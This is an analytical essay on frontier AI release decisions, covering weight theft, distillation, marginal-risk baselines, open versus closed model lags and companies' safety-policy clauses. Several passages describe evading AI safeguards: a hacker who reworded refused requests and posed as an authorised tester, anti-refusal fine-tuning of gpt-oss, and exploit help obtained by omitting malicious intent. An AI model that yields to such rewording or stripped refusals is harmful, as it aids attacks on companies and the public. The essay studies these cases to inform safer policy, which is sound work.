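The security of a model's weights can now affect when a company starts training. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. More than 100 technical staff moved from work on stronger models to projects that included alignment.

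Improving the weights' security before pretraining makes sense because developers save copies of the weights throughout training, so a thief could take a partly trained model months before the company puts any classifier in front of customers. Improving security after a theft doesn't protect the stolen copy.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule that out, although lying publicly about it would be risky for a company with many employees who care about safety. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic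 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also proposed a legal requirement for all companies, which would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

### Would a state share what it stole?

A good objection to emphasizing theft is that the thieves most likely to succeed against a leading AI company are states, which classifiers aren't meant to stop. An intelligence service has its own chemists and hackers, so it needs the model's help less than a novice does. It also has strong reasons to keep a stolen model secret, because publishing it would reveal the theft and give the model to the state's rivals. If it did keep the model secret, novices couldn't use it, and the developer's classifiers would still protect the public from them.

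The objection is easier to assess if $p$ is split into parts. For each kind of thief $k$, let $s_k$ be the chance that this thief takes the weights, and $d_k$ the chance that a copy then reaches the malicious user. When each $s_k$ is small,

$$p \approx \sum_k s_k\,d_k.$$

A developer can lower $s_k$ through better security but has almost no influence over $d_k$. The objection amounts to claiming that $d_k$ is small for states. The table gives an example, again with invented numbers.

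| Thief | Chance of taking the weights ($s_k$) | Chance that a copy reaches the malicious user ($d_k$) | Contribution to $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Criminals | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.027 |
| An insider who posts them online | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Total | 0.20 | | 0.062 |

The objection is a strong one with these numbers, and a developer should not treat every theft as equivalent to releasing the weights. The chance that someone takes the weights is 0.2, but $p$ is only about 0.06. With $e$ at 0.95, the expected uplift is therefore about 11, instead of the 24 it would be if $p$ were 0.2.

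But the objection doesn't settle the matter, because in the example states account for three-quarters of the thefts and only about a quarter of $p$. Most of $p$ comes from criminals and insiders, who are less likely to succeed but more likely to spread what they take. Companies that couldn't stop a major intelligence service can still protect against these people. The two known leaks, of LLaMA and of Mistral's model, also came from people with access to the weights and did not involve states.

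States may also guard stolen weights badly. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency, one of the most capable intelligence services in the world. Other attackers used one of the tools, EternalBlue, in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017, which disrupted hospitals and shipping companies. A state would probably also want to use a stolen model, which means sharing it with military units, contractors and perhaps its own AI companies, any of which could leak it. One of the companies might even retrain the model and release it as its own.

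A state can also be the misuser. Chowdhary recalls Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. Hackers with their own copy of the weights would not have to fear monitoring or bans. In March 2025 Anthropic also added a capability threshold for models that could substantially advance the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Classifiers are supposed to stop other misusers besides the novice, and for some of them $d_k$ is 1 because the thief is also the misuser.

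The states that try hardest to get inside AI companies may not be the ones with the strongest programmes. Prosecutors allege that a former OpenAI engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). Even if true, the allegation doesn't show that anyone was after weights, but it suggests that a developer should not plan only for a few great powers. A state with a smaller programme would also gain more than a great power from a model without safeguards.

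### Distillation

A company can copy capabilities from a hosted model without obtaining its weights. It does this by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The company opens accounts with the hosted service, sends it a great many prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to answer the same way. It then owns the new model's weights.

In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of extracting Claude's abilities on an industrial scale. According to Briefly's *Why AI Companies Are Suddenly Worried About Theft*, it said they had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Google has also reported a rise in attempts to extract its models' abilities. These reports come from companies that sell the targeted models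 and compete with the accused, but only a model's host can see such traffic.

A safety classifier does little to stop distillation, because most of the prompts can be harmless. A company that wants its model to write better software asks for software, and the classifier has no reason to block the request or the answer. The classifier does keep the training data free of instructions for making a nerve agent, but the new model still gets better at reasoning and can apply that skill to dangerous documents that a user supplies. Some research also suggests that a weaker model can gain harmful abilities by training on answers that a classifier let through.

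How much this weakens a classifier depends on how good the copy is and who can get it. Suppose that a distilled model would give a malicious user a share $\delta$ of the original's uplift, and that anyone can run it without a filter. He would use whichever model helps him more. If nobody steals the original weights, he gets

$$\max(1-e,\ \delta)\,U.$$

With $U$ at 100, $e$ at 0.95 and $\delta$ at 0.3 (invented numbers again), his uplift is 30, compared with 5 without the distilled model. Further improvements to the classifier or to the security of the original weights would leave his uplift at 30.

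A distilled copy usually falls short of the original. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, which Amodei wrote, Anthropic argued that distillation can't give China models as good as the best US ones, but can bring Chinese models to within a few months of them with far less computing power than training from scratch. It added that many of the companies doing this publish their weights. Anyone can then run the copy without a filter.

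A developer can defend against distillation better than against the use of stolen weights, because the copier has to collect answers through the developer's own service. The developer can check who opens an account, look for groups of accounts that send similar prompts, limit how much each account may ask, and close the accounts it catches. These measures may slow the copying, but the developer can't take back answers the copier has already saved. They also burden honest customers, because a company that sends Claude thousands of varied questions to test it before buying looks a lot like one collecting training data.

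## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Developers who publish the weights of a capable model usually defend the decision by pointing to what people can already do. Someone planning a cyberattack has search engines, hacking tools and other AI models, so one more model may change little. The risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible is its marginal risk, and the tools used for comparison are the baseline. Closed models make the baseline hard to choose, because they may have a dangerous capability that their classifiers keep most people from using.

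### Six steps for assessing a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made marginal risk central to the debate about open weights. They define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. For each kind of misuse, they ask an assessor to do six things:

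1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the existing risks and defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies against this list and found six of them incomplete. On their own, those six did not show that open models had added risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

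Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. They judged the marginal risk of sexual images made of real people without their consent to be considerable, because people could retrain open image models to depict a particular person and many of these models ran on a phone or laptop. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024, when the researchers knew of no successful malicious use of open models for this purpose. The tests described below show how much the models have improved since.

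The definition allows more than one baseline. An assessor can compare an open release with the world as it is, or with a hypothetical restricted release in which the developer only sells access. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the restricted release would be safer, since users sometimes get past a hosted model's safeguards. They are right, but assuming that those safeguards do nothing makes the open release look safer than it is.

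### One release against several baselines

Suppose a closed model would give a malicious user an uplift ($U$) of 100 without safeguards, and its host's safeguards remove 95% of that ($e = 0.95$), leaving him with 5. The best existing open-weight model gives him 40, and a developer is about to publish a new one that would give him 90. These numbers are invented, and the figures for the open models assume he has already undone any refusal training.

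| Baseline | Uplift from the baseline | What the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| The closed model without its safeguards | 100 | 0 |
| The closed model with its safeguards | 5 | 85 |
| The best existing open-weight model | 40 | 50 |

The developer could truthfully say that its model is weaker than one already on the market. But the malicious user can't get 100 from the closed model, so this comparison says little about what the release does for him. The comparison with the guarded model has the opposite fault, because he already has an open-weight model that gives him 40. What matters is the most he can get today from any source. If $B$ is the uplift from the best existing open-weight model and $N$ the uplift from the new one, the release adds

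$$M = \max\big(0,\; N - \max\big((1-e)U,\ B\big)\big).$$

Here that is $90 - 40 = 50$.

A developer who cites a guarded model as proof that a release adds no risk is therefore assuming that the model's safeguards mostly fail. The release adds nothing only if $(1-e)U$ is at least 90, which means the safeguards remove no more than a tenth of the uplift. If they removed half, the user would get 50 from the closed model and the release would still add 40. A developer may have evidence that jailbreaks of a rival's model are that effective, but it has to present that evidence, because showing that the rival's model is stronger isn't enough.

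A company that sells a guarded model and also publishes an open-weight one can't consistently tell regulators that its classifiers stop 95% of the harm and then justify the open release by saying that its closed model already offers the same help.

Theft of the closed weights changes the figure only slightly. If the user has a 5% chance of getting the stolen weights, the new model adds nothing in that case and 50 otherwise, for an average of 47.5.

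In the same example, the release also makes the closed model's safeguards less valuable. Before the release, they keep the user at 40 instead of 100, so they are worth 60. Afterwards the user can reach 90 anyway, so they are worth only 10, even though the classifier is unchanged and would score just as well in tests. The lost 50 equals the marginal risk of the release, because both are the increase in what the user can get. The safeguards lose as much value as the release adds in uplift whenever the new model is no stronger than the closed one and gives the user more than the guarded service does.

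### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced the choice of baseline in August 2025, when it published the gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests that contributed to the decision to release them. OpenAI's researchers retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. Other developers had mostly reported how often a model refused unsafe prompts, which is little evidence of how safe a model is when anyone can retrain it.

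The first was anti-refusal training, a further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on such prompts fell to nearly 0%, while its score on graduate-level science questions held up. The second was training to improve its abilities in biology and cybersecurity, using data from each field and tools such as a web browser.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch, but is far stronger than the novice with $30,000 in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. Wallace and colleagues note that a real attacker might still do better, because their own training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and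 they did not try to add back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

For biology, OpenAI combined public test questions, its own datasets, and laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. The four main tests covered practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down, finding errors in published procedures, long answers about the stages of making a biological weapon, and troubleshooting unpublished procedures that scientists with doctorates had written from their own work. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with its own closed model, o3.

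| Comparison | Result for the retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3, on the main biology tests | One point ahead on unwritten knowledge, behind on the others |
| Open-weight models, on the main biology tests | Level with the best of them on unwritten knowledge and long answers, slightly ahead on finding errors, clearly ahead on troubleshooting |
| SecureBio's outside biology tests | About level with o3; 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
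| o3, on cybersecurity tests | Never ahead |

The retrained model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in procedures. Filtering the original training data also seemed to have little effect. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological material in the training data for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Once the researchers had removed the models' refusals, the two did about equally well on biology.

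The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model's scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete a whole attack on a simulated network without hints. The retrained model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or stopping too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

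The biology comparison used a "helpful-only" version of o3, which did not refuse requests. OpenAI chose it as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from the closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful project into harmless-looking questions. The cybersecurity comparison used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

The biology comparison sets $e$ from the worked example to 0, which treats o3's safeguards as stopping no misuse. This gives an upper limit on what attackers can get from the closed model, and so a lower limit on what the open release adds. The baseline therefore favors a developer that wants to publish. If o3's safeguards stopped much of the misuse, gpt-oss added more than the comparison suggests.

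But the comparison also supports a claim about absolute risk, which doesn't depend on safeguards. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level of dangerous capability at which its policy requires strong safeguards. If gpt-oss was weaker than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, it was probably below that level too. For this claim, o3 without refusals was a sensible baseline. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had released a month earlier and treated as High in biology, would have been a much worse one, because almost any model would look safe beside it once its safeguards were removed.

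Existing open-weight models are the better baseline for marginal risk, because anyone could already run them without a filter. Compared with those models, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability. Their method probably exaggerated the increase, since they retrained only gpt-oss and the other models would also have improved. But they acknowledge that their test scores don't capture ease of use, which could make a difference. The larger gpt-oss model has about 117 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek R1 and about a trillion for Kimi K2, so many more people could afford to host it.

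### The lag between closed and open models

In August 2025, OpenAI said every model it had tested was well below its High level for cybersecurity. Models then improved quickly. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and reported some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

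The figure combines two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from general technical to expert level. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was not among the strongest even when it came out.

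AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and the simulated networks have no active defenders. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The results cover only cybersecurity, and AISI says they don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps of April 2026 equally fast.

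Refusal training hardly affected the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, the testers asked again. Price was no obstacle either. At list prices, a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the closed Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI argues that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. During those months, organisations with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. The lag protects defenders only if the hosted safeguards work, because otherwise attackers could use the closed models freely from the first day.

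A shorter lag doesn't necessarily make the safeguards less valuable. Let $C(t)$ be the unguarded uplift from the best closed model in month $t$, and suppose that open-weight models reach the same level $L$ months later. As long as the safeguards hold, they keep malicious users from an uplift of

$$C(t) - C(t-L).$$

If closed models improve by a steady $g$ points a month, a lag of $L$ months is a gap of $gL$ points. At 5 points a month, a lag of 8 months is a gap of 40 points and a lag of 5.5 months is a gap of 27.5. (The lags are the midpoints of AISI's two ranges, but the 5 points are invented.) If progress speeds up to 8 points a month, the 5.5-month lag gives a gap of 44 points, more than the 8-month lag gave at the slower rate. Defenders would then have less time to prepare for a larger gain in capability.

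Whether they can use the time depends on how quickly they act. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, compares several ways of releasing a model. In one of them, selected defenders get it first and the public gets it later. The early access helps only if the defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey assumes that both sides succeed at random times with constant rates, $\mu$ for the defenders and $\lambda_S$ for sophisticated attackers. If the head start lasts for a time $\tau$, the chance that the defenders are first is

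$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\Big(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\Big),$$

where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms and has nothing to do with safeguards. The formula applies to AISI's lag if $\tau$ stands for the time until a comparable open-weight model appears. Suppose that defenders need six months on average, and that attackers would need two years on average to get the capability by some other route, such as theft. A lag of 10 months then gives the defenders a 70% chance of being first, and a lag of 4 months gives them 45%.

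Commey's main point is that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get one like it. A state agency can steal weights or distil a hosted model, while a small hospital's IT department can do neither. In his illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still be without one, so publishing the weights from the start would have helped a larger share of the defenders. But it would also have helped nearly all the casual attackers, who would not have looked for a substitute. Each policy Commey compares is best under some assumptions, and the results depend heavily on the ranges he allows for those assumptions. His analysis is therefore more useful for identifying what a developer needs to measure than for choosing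 a policy.

### Whether open models make restrictions on closed ones moot

Tom Uren (2026), who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restricting closed models can no longer achieve much. He thinks governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer, and should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on making public and private systems harder to attack.

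Uren's main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS reconstructed the attacks from files on a server the hacker had used. He presented his work as an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren adds that the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model on his own machine.

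The example weakens both the case for hosted safeguards and the case against open-weight models. If the closed models' safeguards barely reduced the hacker's uplift, the baseline was already high, and an open-weight model of the same ability would have added little. But Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 date from late 2025, and Anthropic gave Fable 5 much stricter cybersecurity classifiers the following June, so the older safeguards' failure doesn't show that the newer ones fail.

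In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe thinks that hosting deterred attackers before GLM-5.2 came out. Even an attacker who got past the safeguards knew that the company hosting the model kept a record, which investigators might later use to learn his methods and targets. GLM-5.2 is capable, and an attacker can run it himself without leaving that record. Saxe expects a black market in access to such models. Saxe concludes that governments should get the best closed models to defenders quickly, even if attackers sometimes gain access too.

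The Addis Ababa case is not a good test of Saxe's claim, because the hacker evidently wasn't worried about leaving records. He edited his own CV on the server he was attacking from. Nobody knows how many careful attackers stayed away. But Saxe may overstate how far open-weight models have come. He relays reports that GLM-5.2 is about as good as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at code and similar work, while AISI found it level with somewhat older models, particularly in long attacks.

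In the worked example, the new open-weight model cuts the value of the closed model's safeguards from 60 to 10. If the developer then releases a closed model with an unguarded uplift of 150, the safeguards on that model are worth 60, because the best open-weight model still gives only 90. "Moot" is therefore too strong a word, since safeguards on new models keep their value as long as closed models stay ahead, even though open releases remove most of the value of older safeguards. Uren's advice to harden computer systems still holds, because each lead lasts only months.

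The argument is also specific to cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first and can often fix them in days. A few months' warning would be much less useful against a new biological weapon, because developing a vaccine and producing enough of it usually take longer. With the same lag, an open release could therefore do much more lasting damage in biology than in cybersecurity.

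### Clauses about rivals

AI companies have written the same reasoning into their safety policies. If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a company's own safeguards prevent less harm, and the company may want to relax them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires in a field if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two levels of danger, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when the framework came out. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* confirmed that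 the company would continue to use the *Preparedness Framework*.

Google DeepMind made a looser reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, saying that some protections lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them, and that Google's own adoption might depend on whether other developers did something similar.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to unilaterally. Its own plans still include classifiers at least as robust as its first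 Constitutional Classifiers.

If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and partly justifies going ahead on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must disclose this in its risk report. It must also compare its models and protections with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, describe the benefits of going ahead, and list what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. When the argument plays a major role, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can't approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve it.

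Some of Anthropic's promises require more caution depending on where its competitors stand. For models that can automate AI research, it will delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their protections, delaying development if necessary.

None of the three companies appears to have publicly invoked these provisions to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI has promised to make an announcement if it does. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it was preparing for, in which one developer pauses for safety while others push ahead, had not yet arisen.

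OpenAI's conditions, which include staying more protective than the rival, work better against a closed rival than against an open-weight one. If two hosting companies each promised to stay more protective than the other, neither could weaken its safeguards below the other's, so they couldn't push each other's standards down. But almost any filter on a hosted service would be more protective than an open-weight model's safeguards, which users can often remove.

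The main constraint would then be the condition about overall risk. In the worked example, dropping the closed model's safeguards would raise what the malicious user can obtain from 40 to 100 before the new release, but only from 90 to 100 after it. A company might describe the smaller increase as not meaningful. The calculation is right for someone who can already run the new model or buy unfiltered access to it. But for a person with a credit card and no technical skill, a famous chatbot that starts answering everything could be a much bigger change. OpenAI would need to estimate the effect on each group separately before relying on the clause.

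In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, raises a different worry, that other companies may use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate measures to compensate. GovAI still thinks it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it won't follow. That seems right as far as honesty goes, but the result still depends on what other companies do, which is the problem Anthropic was trying to solve.

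### Small increases that add up

Each release raises the baseline for the next one. Suppose that a developer may publish a model only if it adds no more than 5 points to what a malicious user can already get. The best open-weight model gives 40, and ten developers in turn publish models that give 45, 50, 55 and so on up to 90. Every one of them passes the test. Together they add

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}(N_k - N_{k-1}) = N_{10} - N_0 = 90 - 40 = 50,$$

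where $N_0$ is the starting level and $N_k$ the uplift from the $k$th new model. That is the same 50 points as the single release in the worked example, which would have failed the test ten times over.

Bengio et al. and Tse et al. warn that small increases can add up in this way. Wallace et al. made the same point about OpenAI's own release. They advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could gradually raise risk to a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

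No single developer can solve this by holding back. If one of the ten withholds its model and a competitor publishes an equally capable one two months later, withholding the first model has kept 5 points of uplift from malicious users for two months. Each developer can truthfully say that its contribution is small, although the total is large. Anthropic cites the same collective problem for its change of policy, and it is a reason for a common rule on releases.

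A fixed baseline would stop the drift. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. That test doesn't become easier to pass as newer models come out. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic similarly compares models with the best AI models of 2023. With the baseline fixed at the starting level of 40, every model in the example after the first fails the 5-point test, and the tenth adds 50.

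A fixed baseline measures how dangerous a capability is, while a moving one measures how much a particular release decision changes. Once a model with an uplift of 90 is public, withholding a second one with the same uplift prevents almost nothing, even though the second one fails the fixed test just as badly. A developer that used only the fixed baseline would withhold models needlessly, and one that used only the moving baseline could take part in a dangerous series of releases without noticing. Tse and colleagues suggest regular reviews of whether the cumulative trend should change the threshold for release, which would catch such a series if the reviewers looked back far enough.

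Their framework also contains a baseline that could make the drift worse. It bases the amount of testing before a release on the model's distance from the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the best closed ones needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. Suppose closed models advance to an unguarded uplift of 200. An open-weight model with an uplift of 90 would then get the simplified evaluation, even if the best open-weight model so far has an uplift of 40. Tse and colleagues also recommend comparing a model with what is already cheap and accessible, and that comparison should take precedence here.

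Gradual increases give defenders more time to adapt than a sudden jump does. Under Kapoor and colleagues' fifth step, which assesses how easily society can defend itself, ten small releases over three years would therefore be rated differently from one large release tomorrow. The extra time helps only if someone uses it, and in fields where defences improve slowly, the ten small releases may end up doing as much harm as the large one.

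## Deciding whether to release weights when no filter can be counted on

A developer that publishes a model's weights must expect some people to run the model without a filter, so it should judge an open release by what a malicious user could get from the model with no safeguards running. On a hosted service, that user gets only what passes through the safeguards, unless they also obtain the weights. A developer can therefore reasonably sell access to a model and still refuse to publish its weights.

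### One model, two answers

Suppose a developer is unwilling to give a malicious user an expected uplift of more than $\theta$. On a hosted service his expected uplift is $U - e(1-p)U$, where $e$ is the share of the uplift that the safeguards remove and $p$ is the chance that he gets the weights. The service is acceptable if

$$U\big[1-e(1-p)\big] \le \theta.$$

Publishing the weights makes $p$ equal to 1. The bracket then also equals 1, and the release is acceptable only if $U \le \theta$.

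Suppose $\theta = 10$. With strong safeguards and security ($e = 0.95$, $p = 0.05$), the developer can host a model with an unguarded uplift of up to about 103. With weaker ones ($e = 0.8$, $p = 0.2$), the limit falls to about 28. The limit for publishing is 10 in both cases. These numbers are invented, but better classifiers don't raise the publishing limit for any values. Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data can help, because it lowers $U$.

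Anthropic's Claude models are an example of the difference. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, which it offers only to vetted organisations, scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development (turning a software flaw into a working attack). Claude Fable 5 is the same model with strong safeguards, but it performed only about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers pass cybersecurity work to that older model. If Anthropic published the weights that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share, everyone would have the abilities of Mythos 5.

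Testers therefore have to decide which safeguards to leave on. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the abilities of closed models such as Opus 4.8 with classifiers and other system-level safeguards switched off. It then tested their resistance to misuse with those safeguards on, as the public would encounter them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers, so no filter on Z.ai's service could affect the results.

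CAISI left every model's refusal training in place and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But it never refused when they gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits and didn't state a malicious purpose. A malicious user might get that help just by not stating the purpose, without changing the weights.

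When estimating the risk of releasing weights, a developer can't subtract the harm that a filter would stop, because the people most likely to cause that harm can leave the filter out. It can allow for the cost of running a very large model, which limits how many people can use it privately. A developer may also reasonably accept some unguarded risk in return for the benefits of open weights, which let outside researchers check its claims and let small companies build on a strong model without paying to train one.

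### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues propose much the same rule in the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026. They argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because anyone can run it anywhere and more people can modify it. They also want developers of open-weight models to measure the most that a well-resourced team could get out of the model by retraining it. The developer of a hosted model can instead test the whole system as customers will use it.

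Using a lower threshold partly overlaps with removing a model's refusals and retraining it for harm before testing. If a developer tests the model with its refusals intact, a lower threshold makes up for the ability that the refusals hide. If the developer has already removed them and retrained the model, the test results include that ability, and the remaining reason for a lower threshold is that the release reaches more people, including people who would never have passed a host's identity checks.

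Tse and colleagues don't quantify how much lower the threshold should be. They recommend weighing together where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible and how well society can withstand the damage. A model might therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year, after hospitals and power companies have repaired their systems. This approach is sensible, but a developer that wants to publish can easily persuade itself that society is ready.

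For hosted models of moderate risk, a companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI relies on identity checks, limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where customers deploy it. All of these require the developer to control users' access to the model, so the developer loses them when it publishes the weights. It also loses any reliable way to label what the model produces. A host can add a watermark to every image, but people who run the model themselves can skip that step or, if the weights produce the watermark, retrain the model to remove it.

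The framework sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, with documentation and ordinary safety practices | The remaining risk must be broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously retrained versions |
| Yellow | Restricts the release or proceeds in stages, for example by hosting the model or giving access to vetted researchers | The risk is tolerable only with safeguards from the developer and from hosting platforms |
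| Red | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again | If the weights are already out, only measures by others remain |

The condition for the green zone applies the rule that a model should be judged by what it can do without safeguards. A hosted model in the yellow zone can stay on sale for years behind classifiers and identity checks, but an open-weight model loses those protections once the developer publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues add that estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open weights, because they depend on how well refusal training survives further training. They want developers to report that uncertainty.

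### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines, a US company founded by former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, released the open-weight model Inkling on 15 July 2026 (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published two weeks later, explains how it assessed Inkling and a smaller version.

The company did not assume the models would keep refusing harmful requests, so it also tested versions that would help with anything. It asked whether the models would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make a familiar harmful ability easier to use. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss had not measured this.

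Company staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. They also paired harmful prompts with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. Four outside organisations got early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI and Handshake AI covered general misuse and conversations with vulnerable people. In a separate study, Thinking Machines retrained the models to find their worst-case abilities.

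In Thinking Machines' own tests, both models scored in line with other open-weight models, and the company concluded that publishing them was unlikely to add material risk. That is reasonable for models that, as the company acknowledged, weren't at the frontier. The same conclusion wouldn't apply to a stronger successor, and the company has not promised to publish the weights of later models. It has not yet said what evidence would justify wider access or make it stop, but it plans to publish those conditions.

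### GLM-5.3 before the weights came out

GLM-5.3 was a harder case because it was much better at hacking than earlier open-weight models. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled settings. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI believed that no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). The framework that Concordia AI later wrote with Z.ai uses GLM-5.3 as its example of a staged release.

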